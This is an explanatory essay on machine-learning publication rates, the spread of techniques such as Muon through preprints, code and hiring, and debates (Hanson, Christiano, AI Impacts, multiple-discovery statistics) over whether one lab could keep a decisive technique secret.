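# Publication rate in machine learning and whether a sudden new technique could be hidden from the field

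## What it would mean to hide a technique, and how machine learning results become public

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) uses it. Researchers post hundreds of papers a day on free public servers, often months before a journal or conference has reviewed them. But the frontier labs, the few companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability, now disclose less than they used to about how they build those models. Competitors should stay fairly close together if important discoveries spread mainly through openly shared papers, but a company that can keep a discovery secret might pull far ahead before anybody outside knows why.

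### Techniques, weights, data and compute

A technique is a method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. It is distinct from the weights, data and compute of a particular model, though people often confuse them. For example, Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, uses a technique called "Attention Residuals". According to Kimi, it lets the network select results from particular earlier layers instead of adding them all up uniformly. K3's weights are the 2.8 trillion numbers that training produced, and anyone who has the file can run the model without understanding how it was made. The data are what a model learns from. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives a figure of 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for K3's predecessor. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and it requires chips and time.

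A company can publish one of these and withhold another. Moonshot had published K3's two main architectural changes before the launch, but *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* still listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed at that point. Moonshot then released the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. That made K3 an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

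Other labs hold back finished models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described an OpenAI model that could earn a gold-medal score at the most prestigious mathematics competition but that the public would not get for months. A hidden model is weak evidence of a hidden technique, because its makers may have used well-known methods with more compute than anyone else has.

Techniques and compute can partly substitute for each other. "Effective compute" combines them by multiplying the compute a developer uses by the gain from better techniques. Kimi credits K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, so the same chips provide roughly 2.5 times as much effective compute. Across the field, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite an estimate that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level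 of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is close to a threefold gain a year. Frontier training compute has also grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year.

### How a result gets out

The history of one technique, Muon, illustrates the routes to publication. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors on a batch of training data into small changes to its weights. For each layer, these changes form a matrix, or grid of numbers, that is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Muon replaces it with the nearest matrix that is equally strong in all directions. Any matrix M factors into UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strength in each direction, and Muon keeps only UVᵀ.

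Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and at first it had no paper. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released it in *Muon*, a blog post with working code, and the citation they supply points to that post. By July 2025 Moonshot had used a modified version to train K2, a model with one trillion parameters. The company explained the modification, a fix for unstable training called QK-clip, in its technical report on the model. Company reports like this often appear on the same servers as academic papers, but the company alone decides what to include.

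Academic papers usually come out twice, first as a preprint, which authors make public before peer review or without it. Most machine learning preprints go to a server called arXiv. According to its timetable, *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 2 p.m. US Eastern time from Monday to Thursday normally appears at 8 p.m. the same day. Over a weekend the wait is at most about three and a quarter days, unless there is a holiday or a moderator steps in. Moderators check that a paper belongs on the server but do not peer-review it; *Volunteer moderators* describes a typical day's work as checking ten papers in ten minutes.

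Review comes later, if the authors submit the paper to a conference. A preprint on why Muon outperforms Adam, the older standard optimizer, was posted in September 2025. By 3 October, timkellogg.me was discussing it on the social network Bluesky, in the thread *Muon optimizer learns more from rare data than Adam* (2025). *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) cites the same paper as part of the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main venues, but people who follow preprints had known the result since the previous autumn.

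Released code fills in much of what papers leave out. Large training runs spread a model over many chips, and the standard software gives each chip a share of the optimizer's numbers regardless of where one matrix ends and the next begins. That works for Adam, which treats every number separately, but Muon needs whole matrices. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents a distributed optimizer that hands out complete layers instead. The team released a library of optimizers with it. Someone who knew the idea behind Muon but had no such software would still have a lot of engineering to do.

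Releasing a model's weights also reveals its design. Before Moonshot released K3's weights, one outside estimate was 50 billion active parameters per token. The model card published with the weights, *Kimi K3*, gives the figure as 104 billion, along with the number of layers and the mix of attention types.

Results also spread through talks, through conversation and when people change jobs. Staff who move take tacit knowledge with them, the know-how that papers do not convey, such as which settings tend to make a large run fail. Mostofa Patwary, one of the NVIDIA authors, appears to be the researcher of that name who co-wrote a 2017 paper on scaling while at the Chinese company Baidu. Baidu had published that work, so his move did not leak it, but unpublished experience also spreads through moves like this.

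All of this is diffusion, the spread of techniques and abilities by any route from the group that has them to others. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that an ability usually gets cheaper to copy after its first demonstration, partly because know-how spreads and partly because chips and algorithms improve. A rival may also reach the same result independently, which historians of science call multiple discovery.

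### Existence, method and importance

Outsiders may not know that an advance exists, how it works, or how much it matters.

In one recent case, the public learned that a discovery existed without learning the method behind it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government, but until that week the public did not know there was anything to find. Both companies are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The finding is a piece of mathematics rather than a technique for building AI, but the same kinds of secrecy apply to both. It is also a multiple discovery, because the two companies found the weaknesses separately before either had spoken about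 them publicly. Since the announcement, anyone else who wants to look for the weaknesses knows that the search can succeed.

Outsiders cannot cite a technique while its existence is secret, so all the known examples are ones that have since been revealed. They are weak evidence of how many techniques are still hidden.

The importance of a published technique can go unnoticed even when nobody conceals it. In 2015 Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published a way of generating data by gradually destroying the structure in real examples and training a model to reverse the process. Such systems, called diffusion models, are now a standard way of producing images and sound. The paper drew relatively little attention at the time, according to freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. *Diffusion models are autoencoders* (2022) dates the take-off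 to the end of 2019, after a further paper by Song and Ermon, and *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) traces much of the modern design to work by Ho and colleagues five years after the original. For about four years, the original paper was public but few people built on it. It is hard to say how much of that delay was oversight, because the later papers also added pieces that the first one lacked.

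Muon's rule was also, in a sense, already in print, inside an older and more complicated optimizer called Shampoo. Shampoo multiplies the matrix of changes G on both sides by a correction built from running averages. Khona and colleagues point out that with the averaging switched off, Shampoo's update becomes (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4). When G is written as UΣVᵀ, each correction contributes Σ^(−1/2). Together the two corrections cancel Σ, leaving UVᵀ, which is Muon's rule.

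A few readers usually notice the importance of such papers. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, the Baidu paper that Patwary co-authored, reported that accuracy improves in a regular way as data and models grow. A 2018 blog review with the same title described "far-reaching implications that could even impact company strategies", two years before OpenAI's better-known paper on such scaling laws. OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3, a much larger language model, in May 2020 "to remarkably little interest from researchers", according to the essay *Scaling Hypothesis*, but the essay's author was very interested. Readers who notice may still lack the compute, or the employer, to act on what they see.

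### RAND's definition and its six properties

RAND calls a technique an "algorithmic insight". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term for "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially affect an AI system's efficiency, capability, ease of deployment or a similar quality that developers want. They include both the idea and its practical implementation. They exclude weights, raw datasets and compute. They also exclude public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error), unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation.

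They sort insights by the stage at which they apply:

- **Training:** architectures such as the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, as well as optimizers, scaling laws and ways of cleaning data.
- **Post-training:** methods that improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to shape its behaviour.
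- **Inference:** ways of making a finished model run faster or answer better, such as storing its numbers at lower precision.

The boundaries between these categories are loose. For example, RAND lists chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, as an example of both post-training and inference.

RAND then lists six properties of an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard it is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to whoever takes it. The table applies these properties to Muon's rule, as if its inventors had tried to keep it secret, and to a company's complete in-house training pipeline.

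| Property | A one-sentence trick (Muon's rule) | A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much there is to carry away | Anyone can memorise it | A thief has to copy files |
| Access: who needs it for their work | A few researchers at first, then everyone who can read the training code | Many engineers, most of whom know only their own part |
| Medium: where it lives | Heads, messages, a few lines of code | Code, configuration files, internal documents, tacit knowledge |
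| Observability: what outsiders can infer | Very little from the finished model's behaviour | Some results, such as speed and price, but few details |
| Transferability: how well it works elsewhere | High: it went from a 124-million-parameter test model to a trillion-parameter one | Low as a whole, because it fits one company's chips and software |
| Shelf life: how long it stays valuable | Possibly short, since a rival may hit on it any day | Longer, until rivals build an equivalent or new hardware dates it |

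A pipeline is hard to leak because it is so large, but a trick stays secret only if the people who know it keep quiet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, and participants in their workshop thought that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A trick may also not stay current for long, since Khona and colleagues list ten variants of Muon less than two years after the original post.

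In practice the two cases often overlap. Muon can be described in one sentence, but it needed QK-clip at one company and a new distributed optimizer at another before it worked well on very large models. A rival who overheard that sentence would still have to do the engineering, and would need enough chips and skilled people to use the idea. How long a secret is worth having therefore depends only partly on the size of the idea.

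### What "decisive" and "sudden" mean

An advance is decisive if its holder can secure a lasting advantage before rivals catch up. This depends on the holder's lead, which is how many months its ability is ahead of its rivals', and on how long it needs to make its advantage permanent. A six-month lead is decisive if the holder needs three months, but not if it needs five years. The scenario people most often have in mind is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that its ability soon rises far above the human level.

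An advance is sudden if most of its gain arrives in one step, before rivals can notice and respond. RAND's figures give a rough yardstick. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the 2.5-fold gain that Kimi reports for K3 is worth ten or eleven months of ordinary progress in technique. K3 came a year after K2, so that gain was not sudden. A single technique that gave a tenfold gain would be sudden, because it would deliver more than two years of such progress in one step.

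Even so, the lead would be shorter than two years, because rivals also add compute. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, they would close a tenfold gap in about ten months without learning the secret. This estimate holds only if past rates continue and extra compute can substitute for the missing technique. If the technique produced an ability that known methods could not reach at any scale, rivals would have to discover the technique themselves or steal it.

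The question is whether one group could find a technique that is both sudden and decisive, and keep others from learning how it works until its advantage is secure. The group could reveal that it had made an advance, as long as it kept the method secret. One view is that no decisive technique could stay hidden for long, because rivals would soon discover it, infer it or hire someone who knows it. Another is that a single group could keep such a secret, at least for the limited time it would need. A third is that the decisive parts are already in published papers, and the advantage will go to whoever first recognises and combines them.

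## How many papers appear each day and how many anyone can read

In October 2026 arXiv received about 1,360 papers a day across all the fields it covers, up from about 330 a day ten years earlier. The October count comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The September counts below come from Boboris (2026), *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog.

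| Month | Submissions, all fields | Per calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | 1,345 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | 1,360 |

Growth has sped up. From September 2016 to September 2024, the doubling time was about 7.5 years, which is growth of roughly 10% a year. From September 2024 to September 2026, it was about two years, or roughly 40% a year. The doubling time for a count that rises from N₁ to N₂ in t years is t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁).

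A "submission" here seems to mean a paper that arXiv accepted. *Monthly Submissions* (2026) lists a running total of 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026. Adding the 2,431 older articles that arXiv imported from elsewhere gives exactly the number of articles available on the server, so the total includes no rejected papers. If arXiv compiles its monthly counts in the same way, a year at October's rate would add about 506,000 papers, or a sixth of its total after almost 35 years.

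### Counting machine learning papers once

Computer science is the most relevant part of arXiv here. *Article statistics for 2025* gives 136,823 new computer science papers for that year, or about 375 per calendar day. The busiest months were May and October, around when authors submit to two of the field's main conferences.

The same page lists another 15,395 "cross-lists", which can lead to double counting. Every paper on arXiv has one primary category, but its authors can ask for it to be cross-listed in others. Most machine learning papers belong to one of four computer science categories: machine learning (cs.LG), artificial intelligence (cs.AI), computation and language (cs.CL) and computer vision (cs.CV). For example, a paper that tests chatbots as shopping assistants has cs.CL as its primary category but also appeared in the cs.LG list for Friday 12 June 2026, so adding up the two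 lists would count it twice.

That day's cs.LG list had 314 entries, but only 121 were new papers with cs.LG as their primary category. The rest were cross-lists and revised versions of older papers. The cs.AI list for Friday 20 February 2026 had 260 entries, of which 67 were new papers with cs.AI as their primary category. Monthly lists can also overstate the number of new papers. *Authors and titles for July 2026* (2026) has 4,580 entries for cs.AI, or about 200 per working day. That is about three times the number of new papers in the 20 February list, most likely because the monthly list includes cross-lists.

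Only some of the 121 new papers were relevant to building better models. Of the first ten on the list, perhaps four or five propose something that could make a language model better or cheaper, such as a new form of attention or a way to run models with most numbers stored in four bits. One of the others is about maintaining Scania trucks. Ten papers are too few for an estimate, but they show how wide a range of subjects "machine learning" now covers.

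### How much of the rise comes from AI-assisted writing

Boboris writes that AI tools are contributing to the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. The blogger telescoper (2026) attributes most of the growth to AI, but neither source gives a measurement of AI's share.

If arXiv had kept growing at its 2016–2024 rate, it would have received roughly 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received about 15,600 more, so nearly 40% of the month's papers were in excess of the trend. Some of the excess must come from research that AI made quicker, and some from the growing number of people who work on AI, so it is not a count of papers written by AI. Chatbots also surely wrote much of the text of some papers within the old trend.

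Part of the acceleration could have happened without any change in how people write. Computer science has been growing faster than the rest of arXiv for years. It grew about 22% a year between 2021 and 2025, from about 61,000 new papers to 136,823. As its share of arXiv increases, arXiv's overall growth speeds up too. But 22% annual growth in computer science cannot make arXiv as a whole grow by 40%, so something else changed after 2024, and AI tools are the obvious candidate.

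The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could produce, and moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a general cap as a stopgap. Gault (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media that a researcher can now submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told the site that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers.

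The cap followed several other restrictions. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. In May arXiv announced one-year bans for researchers who submit AI "slop".

Submissions still rose in October. One reason may be that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns. Most researchers probably write fewer than two papers a month, so the cap would not affect them. October is also a busy month. Computer science submissions rose 7% from September to October in 2025, while submissions across all fields rose 4% over the same months in 2026. The cap may therefore have held the total down a little, but one month is too short to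 tell.

### Papers and ideas

The number of papers is a poor guide to the number of ideas. Gault describes arXiv's complaints about thin, narrow papers and about "salami" papers, where researchers slice one study into several articles. If the cap leads those researchers to combine their articles, there will be fewer papers but just as many ideas. Muon and the ten variants of it that NVIDIA's researchers list are closer to one idea with ten adjustments than to eleven separate ideas.

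Paper counts can also be too low. Muon would not have appeared in any arXiv total when it came out, because it was a blog post. Moonshot's technical report on K2 counts as one paper, although it covers the model's optimizer, its training data and much else. A technique that a frontier lab keeps secret adds nothing to the count, so it is impossible to tell from a rising total whether the labs are publishing a larger or smaller share of what they know.

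### How much people can read

Reading a title and skimming an abstract takes about two minutes. At that speed, covering an average day's computer science papers in 2025 would take 12.5 hours, seven days a week. The 121 new papers in the cs.LG list of 12 June alone would take four hours. Someone who reads ten papers a week properly reads 520 a year, or about 0.4% of the computer science total.

A company can divide up the reading, however. A lab with 400 researchers could look at every new computer science paper by giving each researcher one a day. The whole field has far more readers. In *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) counted 46,097 researchers who posted their first AI preprint on arXiv in 2019 alone. About 92 AI preprints appeared per day that year.

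So there are enough people to look at every paper, but it is much harder to get each paper to someone who can see its uses. A specialist in computer vision may read a paper on optimizers, find it sound, and not realize that it would halve the cost of training a language model. Even the right reader then has to check whether the claimed gain is real, which takes compute and days of work instead of two minutes. A lab can do that for only a small part of what its staff skim.

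The papers have also become harder to read, at least by the usual readability formulas. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, with millions from arXiv and the medical database PubMed. NeurIPS accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. Skimming a single year's accepted papers would now take 150 hours, so there are too many to read even after peer review.

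Their main measure is the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). Higher scores mean easier text. The average score of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Over the same period, acronyms in titles rose from 0.33 to 3.21 per 100 words. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts occur fewer than ten times in the whole collection, compared with 79% in science generally, so a reader who learns one will seldom see it again. Words that stress how new or important a result is became about 50% more common between 2015 and 2024, which makes it harder to pick out important papers by their abstracts.

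Rangarajan and Krishnan have much weaker evidence for their worry that hard papers go unread. The most-cited tenth of NeurIPS papers score 20.8 on average for readability, and the least-cited tenth score 18.7. Cutting two words from every sentence would produce the same difference. A difference that small seems unlikely to decide whether an expert notices a paper, and better-known groups may simply write more polished abstracts. The formula also penalises long words that specialists read easily. When Rangarajan and Krishnan had six open-weight language models rate the same abstracts, the ratings stayed roughly level until 2022 and then improved. They attribute the improvement to AI-assisted writing, which tends to have the surface fluency that such models rate highly.

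### Attention in large fields

A bigger literature could also change which papers people notice. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans (2021) used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study how the distribution of citations within a subject changed as the number of papers published each year grew.

Citations became more concentrated as subjects grew. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The top 0.1%'s share rose from 1.5% to 5.7%, while the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to slightly over 20%. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it. Those that did usually rose quickly.

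Chu and Evans attribute this to overload. Readers and reviewers who cannot read everything rely on work they all know, and they understand a new paper mainly by how it relates to that work. A paper that does not fit gets little attention, and hundreds of newer papers appear before it can build a following. Computer science on arXiv alone is now larger than electrical engineering was at the top of that range.

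The finding may not carry over fully to machine learning. The data end in 2014, before most of the field's recent growth, and citations measure what authors acknowledge, which can differ from what engineers use. Search engines that list highly cited papers first also spread during the period and could account for some of the concentration. Unlike in many fields, people in machine learning can often test a new method on a small model within hours. The transformer displaced older designs for language models within a few years of its publication in 2017, and Muon spread even faster. Chu and Evans describe the chances of an average new paper, so a few rapid successes are compatible with their results.

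Papers that attract attention do so quickly. Tang and colleagues put the average time to an AI preprint's first citation at about 0.2 years, or ten weeks, for 2014–2019, one-fifth of the average for 2000–2007. This probably exaggerates the change, because they collected their preprints in February 2020. A 2019 paper first cited after two years could not enter the average, while a 2003 paper with the same wait could. Reference lists have also grown, from an average of about 11 entries at NeurIPS in 1987 to 55 in 2024 by Rangarajan and Krishnan's count, so a new paper has more chances to be cited. Still, ten weeks is less time than most conferences need to review a paper.

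### What filters let through

Researchers rely on other people or software to choose what they read. Many follow colleagues and a few prolific social media accounts that pick out papers every day. This works well for results that can be stated in one sentence and come from authors with a following. A complicated result from an unknown group is much less likely to be noticed.

Citation counts and citation alerts are better at finding work that has already proved useful, but they are slow. Citation counts would have made the original paper on diffusion models look unremarkable for years. Recommenders, which suggest papers similar to those a user has read or saved, might also have missed it, because its method came from the physics of systems out of equilibrium and few people who worked on generating images would have had such papers in their libraries.

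AI summaries let one person get through far more papers, including badly written ones. But a summary normally repeats what the authors thought was important. A good summary of Shampoo, for example, would probably not have mentioned the simpler rule inside it that became Muon. To find something like that, a reader has to ask the right question, and so does an AI system that searches the literature on its own. Judging papers one at a time also misses results that matter only in combination, and there are far more possible combinations than papers.

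Competing labs also use much the same filters. Their researchers follow the same accounts, attend the same conferences and search with the same tools, so if one lab misses a paper, the others probably will too. A lab therefore gains more from a filter nobody else uses than from a slightly better version of the common one. Examples might include a researcher trained in physics or a habit of rereading old papers whenever compute gets cheaper.

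The size of the field helps an idea spread once people notice it, because thousands of researchers are ready to test it, vary it and write it up within weeks. It also makes an unnoticed idea easier to miss, since every new paper competes with it for the same two minutes of a reader's time. A lab that spotted such an idea could gain an advantage from a public paper. It would only have to keep secret which paper it was using, although any rival could read the same paper the next day.

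## The view that no decisive technique could stay hidden for long

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano both expect advanced AI to change the world quickly, but neither expects one small group to do it alone. Their arguments, together with older work in the sociology of science, make a case against one group gaining a decisive lead from a hidden technique. Progress in technique is the sum of many small contributions, and whatever one group finds, others are close to finding. A group that shares nothing also loses access to what the others share, so no group gets far ahead on technique alone.

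### Many small contributions

Hanson argued his side in a 2008 blog debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thought a single AI might go from unnoticed to dominant within weeks. The exchange is called the AI-Foom debate, "foom" being slang for explosive self-improvement. Hanson's *Wrapping Up* (2008) reduces the dispute to how much "content" and "architecture" each matter. Content is a system's small modular features, and architecture is its most important and least modular ones. If AI systems improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards and share it, the whole industry might grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project would get far ahead of the rest. That would require architecture to matter a great deal and one group to find many insights about it in quick succession.

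Twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. Hanson thought even that was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world, and he saw no evidence of such a series of insights. He thought AI research looked like endless variations on a few recycled ideas.

Techniques have since improved much more than that suggests. At the eight-month halving time that RAND cites, efficiency rose roughly 90,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But many groups contributed to those gains. The transformer and the Adam optimizer, for example, came from different teams, and both published. Hanson seems to have underestimated how much there was to find, but he was more accurate about how widely the discoveries would be spread among groups.

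Hanson returned to the subject in 2018, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?* Progress is "lumpy" if it comes in a few large advances, and a team that finds a large one might get far ahead. Hanson argues that most of the value in innovation generally comes from many small advances, so AI would have to be unusual for this to happen. Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go better without human knowledge of the game than earlier versions had with it. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

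Hanson also proposed a test that divides each paper's citation count by the average for papers from the same field and year. For most fields, the resulting distributions fall on the same roughly lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers, but he expected that they would not be.

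I would be a mistake to lean on this test too heavily.

Hanson soon added that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same curve however large its biggest advances were. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on the value of patents would be more direct. Chu and Evans found that citations become more concentrated as a field grows, so a top-heavy pattern in machine learning could also be an effect of size. Because a lognormal curve is lopsided, a field can be no lumpier than others and still have a few advances many times larger than the average. The test also leaves out techniques that are kept secret.

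One commenter on the post brought up the first nuclear bomb. It combined many small improvements that each added nothing alone to the largest nuclear explosion anyone could produce, but together raised the maximum yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

### Worse versions and sudden jumps

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that we should expect few such jumps in AI because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. He applies this to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The best system would therefore arrive in a world that already had systems nearly as good. Yudkowsky disputed the essay in a 2021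 exchange with Christiano.

Smooth growth in ability counts against a hidden lead only if other groups build some of the slightly worse versions that come first, or at least learn about them. One group could build all of those versions itself and keep them secret too. The worse version also has to be nearly as useful as the better one, which was not true of the atomic bomb.

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group AI Impacts expanded until 2020, looked for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers began with around ninety suggestions (AI Impacts, 2019) and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from building height to the strength of chess programs. They extrapolated each trend and measured how many years early each advance arrived. For example, suppose a record of 600 units had been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention took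 it to 800. That would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point definitely broke from it.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Jumps of ten years or more | 88 |
| Events that produced them | 63 |
| Jumps of 100 years or more | 39 |
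| Jumps that were both large and robust | 14 |
| Events that produced the large, robust jumps | 10 |

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it studied. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten abrupt advances, including the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The other advances include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it.

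Few of these look like cases of one group knowing a trick that others lacked. The *Great Eastern* seems to have existed because its engineer thought a giant ship would be a good idea, and it lost money for years. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners because aircraft had been getting faster for years without the range to make the crossing. Worse aircraft did come first, as Christiano would expect, and although they couldn't cross the Atlantic, anyone could watch them improve. Grace points out that an observer who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles. Outsiders could not make such a prediction about a technique whose earlier versions were also secret.

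Jumps often come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1986 researchers found a new class of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from around 30 kelvin to over 90 the next year and about 125 by 1988. In an open field, many groups can join in after the first discovery. If one lab made such a discovery in secret, it might make the next few as well.

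Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. This is weaker evidence against decisive techniques than it seems, because AI moves so fast that a lead of a few years could well be decisive. At the rate RAND cites, ten years of progress is a gain of about 33,000-fold. A sudden tenfold gain is worth only about 27 months, so the study would not have counted it. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the previous trend by Grace's account, although that trend was very short.

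Hanson argued more recently, in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), that several unlikely things would have to happen together. Very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. If each had a one-in-twenty chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in 8,000. But a reader objected that the first two seem correlated, since an AI that could improve itself would also make fast progress. Secrecy may also be correlated with them, because owners have the most reason to hide their most powerful techniques.

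### What one group finds, others are close to finding

Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton worked from 264 in a 1961 paper, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 1,434. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes the usual explanation, which is that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem.

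Researchers can keep rediscovering the same result for decades without anyone noticing. Kolata (2006), in *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered*, describes researchers who published a rule for choosing between forecasts and then learned that others had found it at least 16 times since the 1950s.

But lists like these leave out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is. They also leave out what nobody found. Merton himself warned that historians seldom know how many people worked on a problem and failed, so a discovery is "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has properly identified.

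A simple model includes the missing cases. Suppose many people might find a certain thing, each independently and with a small chance, and let m be the average number who would find it in a given period. The number who actually do so follows a Poisson distribution. Nobody finds it with probability e^(−m), and exactly one person does with probability m·e^(−m). The rest, 1 − e^(−m) − m·e^(−m), is the chance of two or more finders. History records only what somebody found, so the share of known discoveries that are multiples is

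(1 − e^(−m) − m·e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m)).

| Expected finders, m | Nobody finds it | One finder | Two or more | Multiples as a share of things found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

A lab with a secret technique faces a higher risk of a rival finding it than the percentages in the last column. If the expected number of rival finders is one, the chance that at least one rival finds the technique is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. This is higher than the column's 42% because a multiple counts as one discovery but has at least two finders, each with a rival. With three expected rivals, the chance is 95%.

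For most research, m seems to be far below one. Clancy reviews several attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. In the Poisson model, that implies an m of about 0.06. For US patents, the rate of simultaneous invention was about 0.02%.

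But important problems attract more people. In the same protein database, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Multiplying an m of 0.06 by 50 gives 3, enough to make multiple discovery the normal result. Clancy concludes that several people are likely to find the same idea if they can see in advance that it will matter. Far fewer people look for ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect.

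The number of groups that want a result can be much larger than the number that are close to the idea behind it. Everyone is working on cheaper ways to train language models, for example, but one lab might find one using an idea from an area its rivals are not looking at, as happened when diffusion models came out of non-equilibrium physics.

The evidence also counts against the model's assumption of independence. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined 12,564 influential papers that had largely displaced the earlier work they built on. They treated papers that displaced the same earlier work as multiples. A few discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson distribution predicts, and the same pattern appeared in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in the protein database. Two papers can displace the same work without making the same discovery, so the citation method probably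 overcounts multiples, but the other collections do not have that problem.

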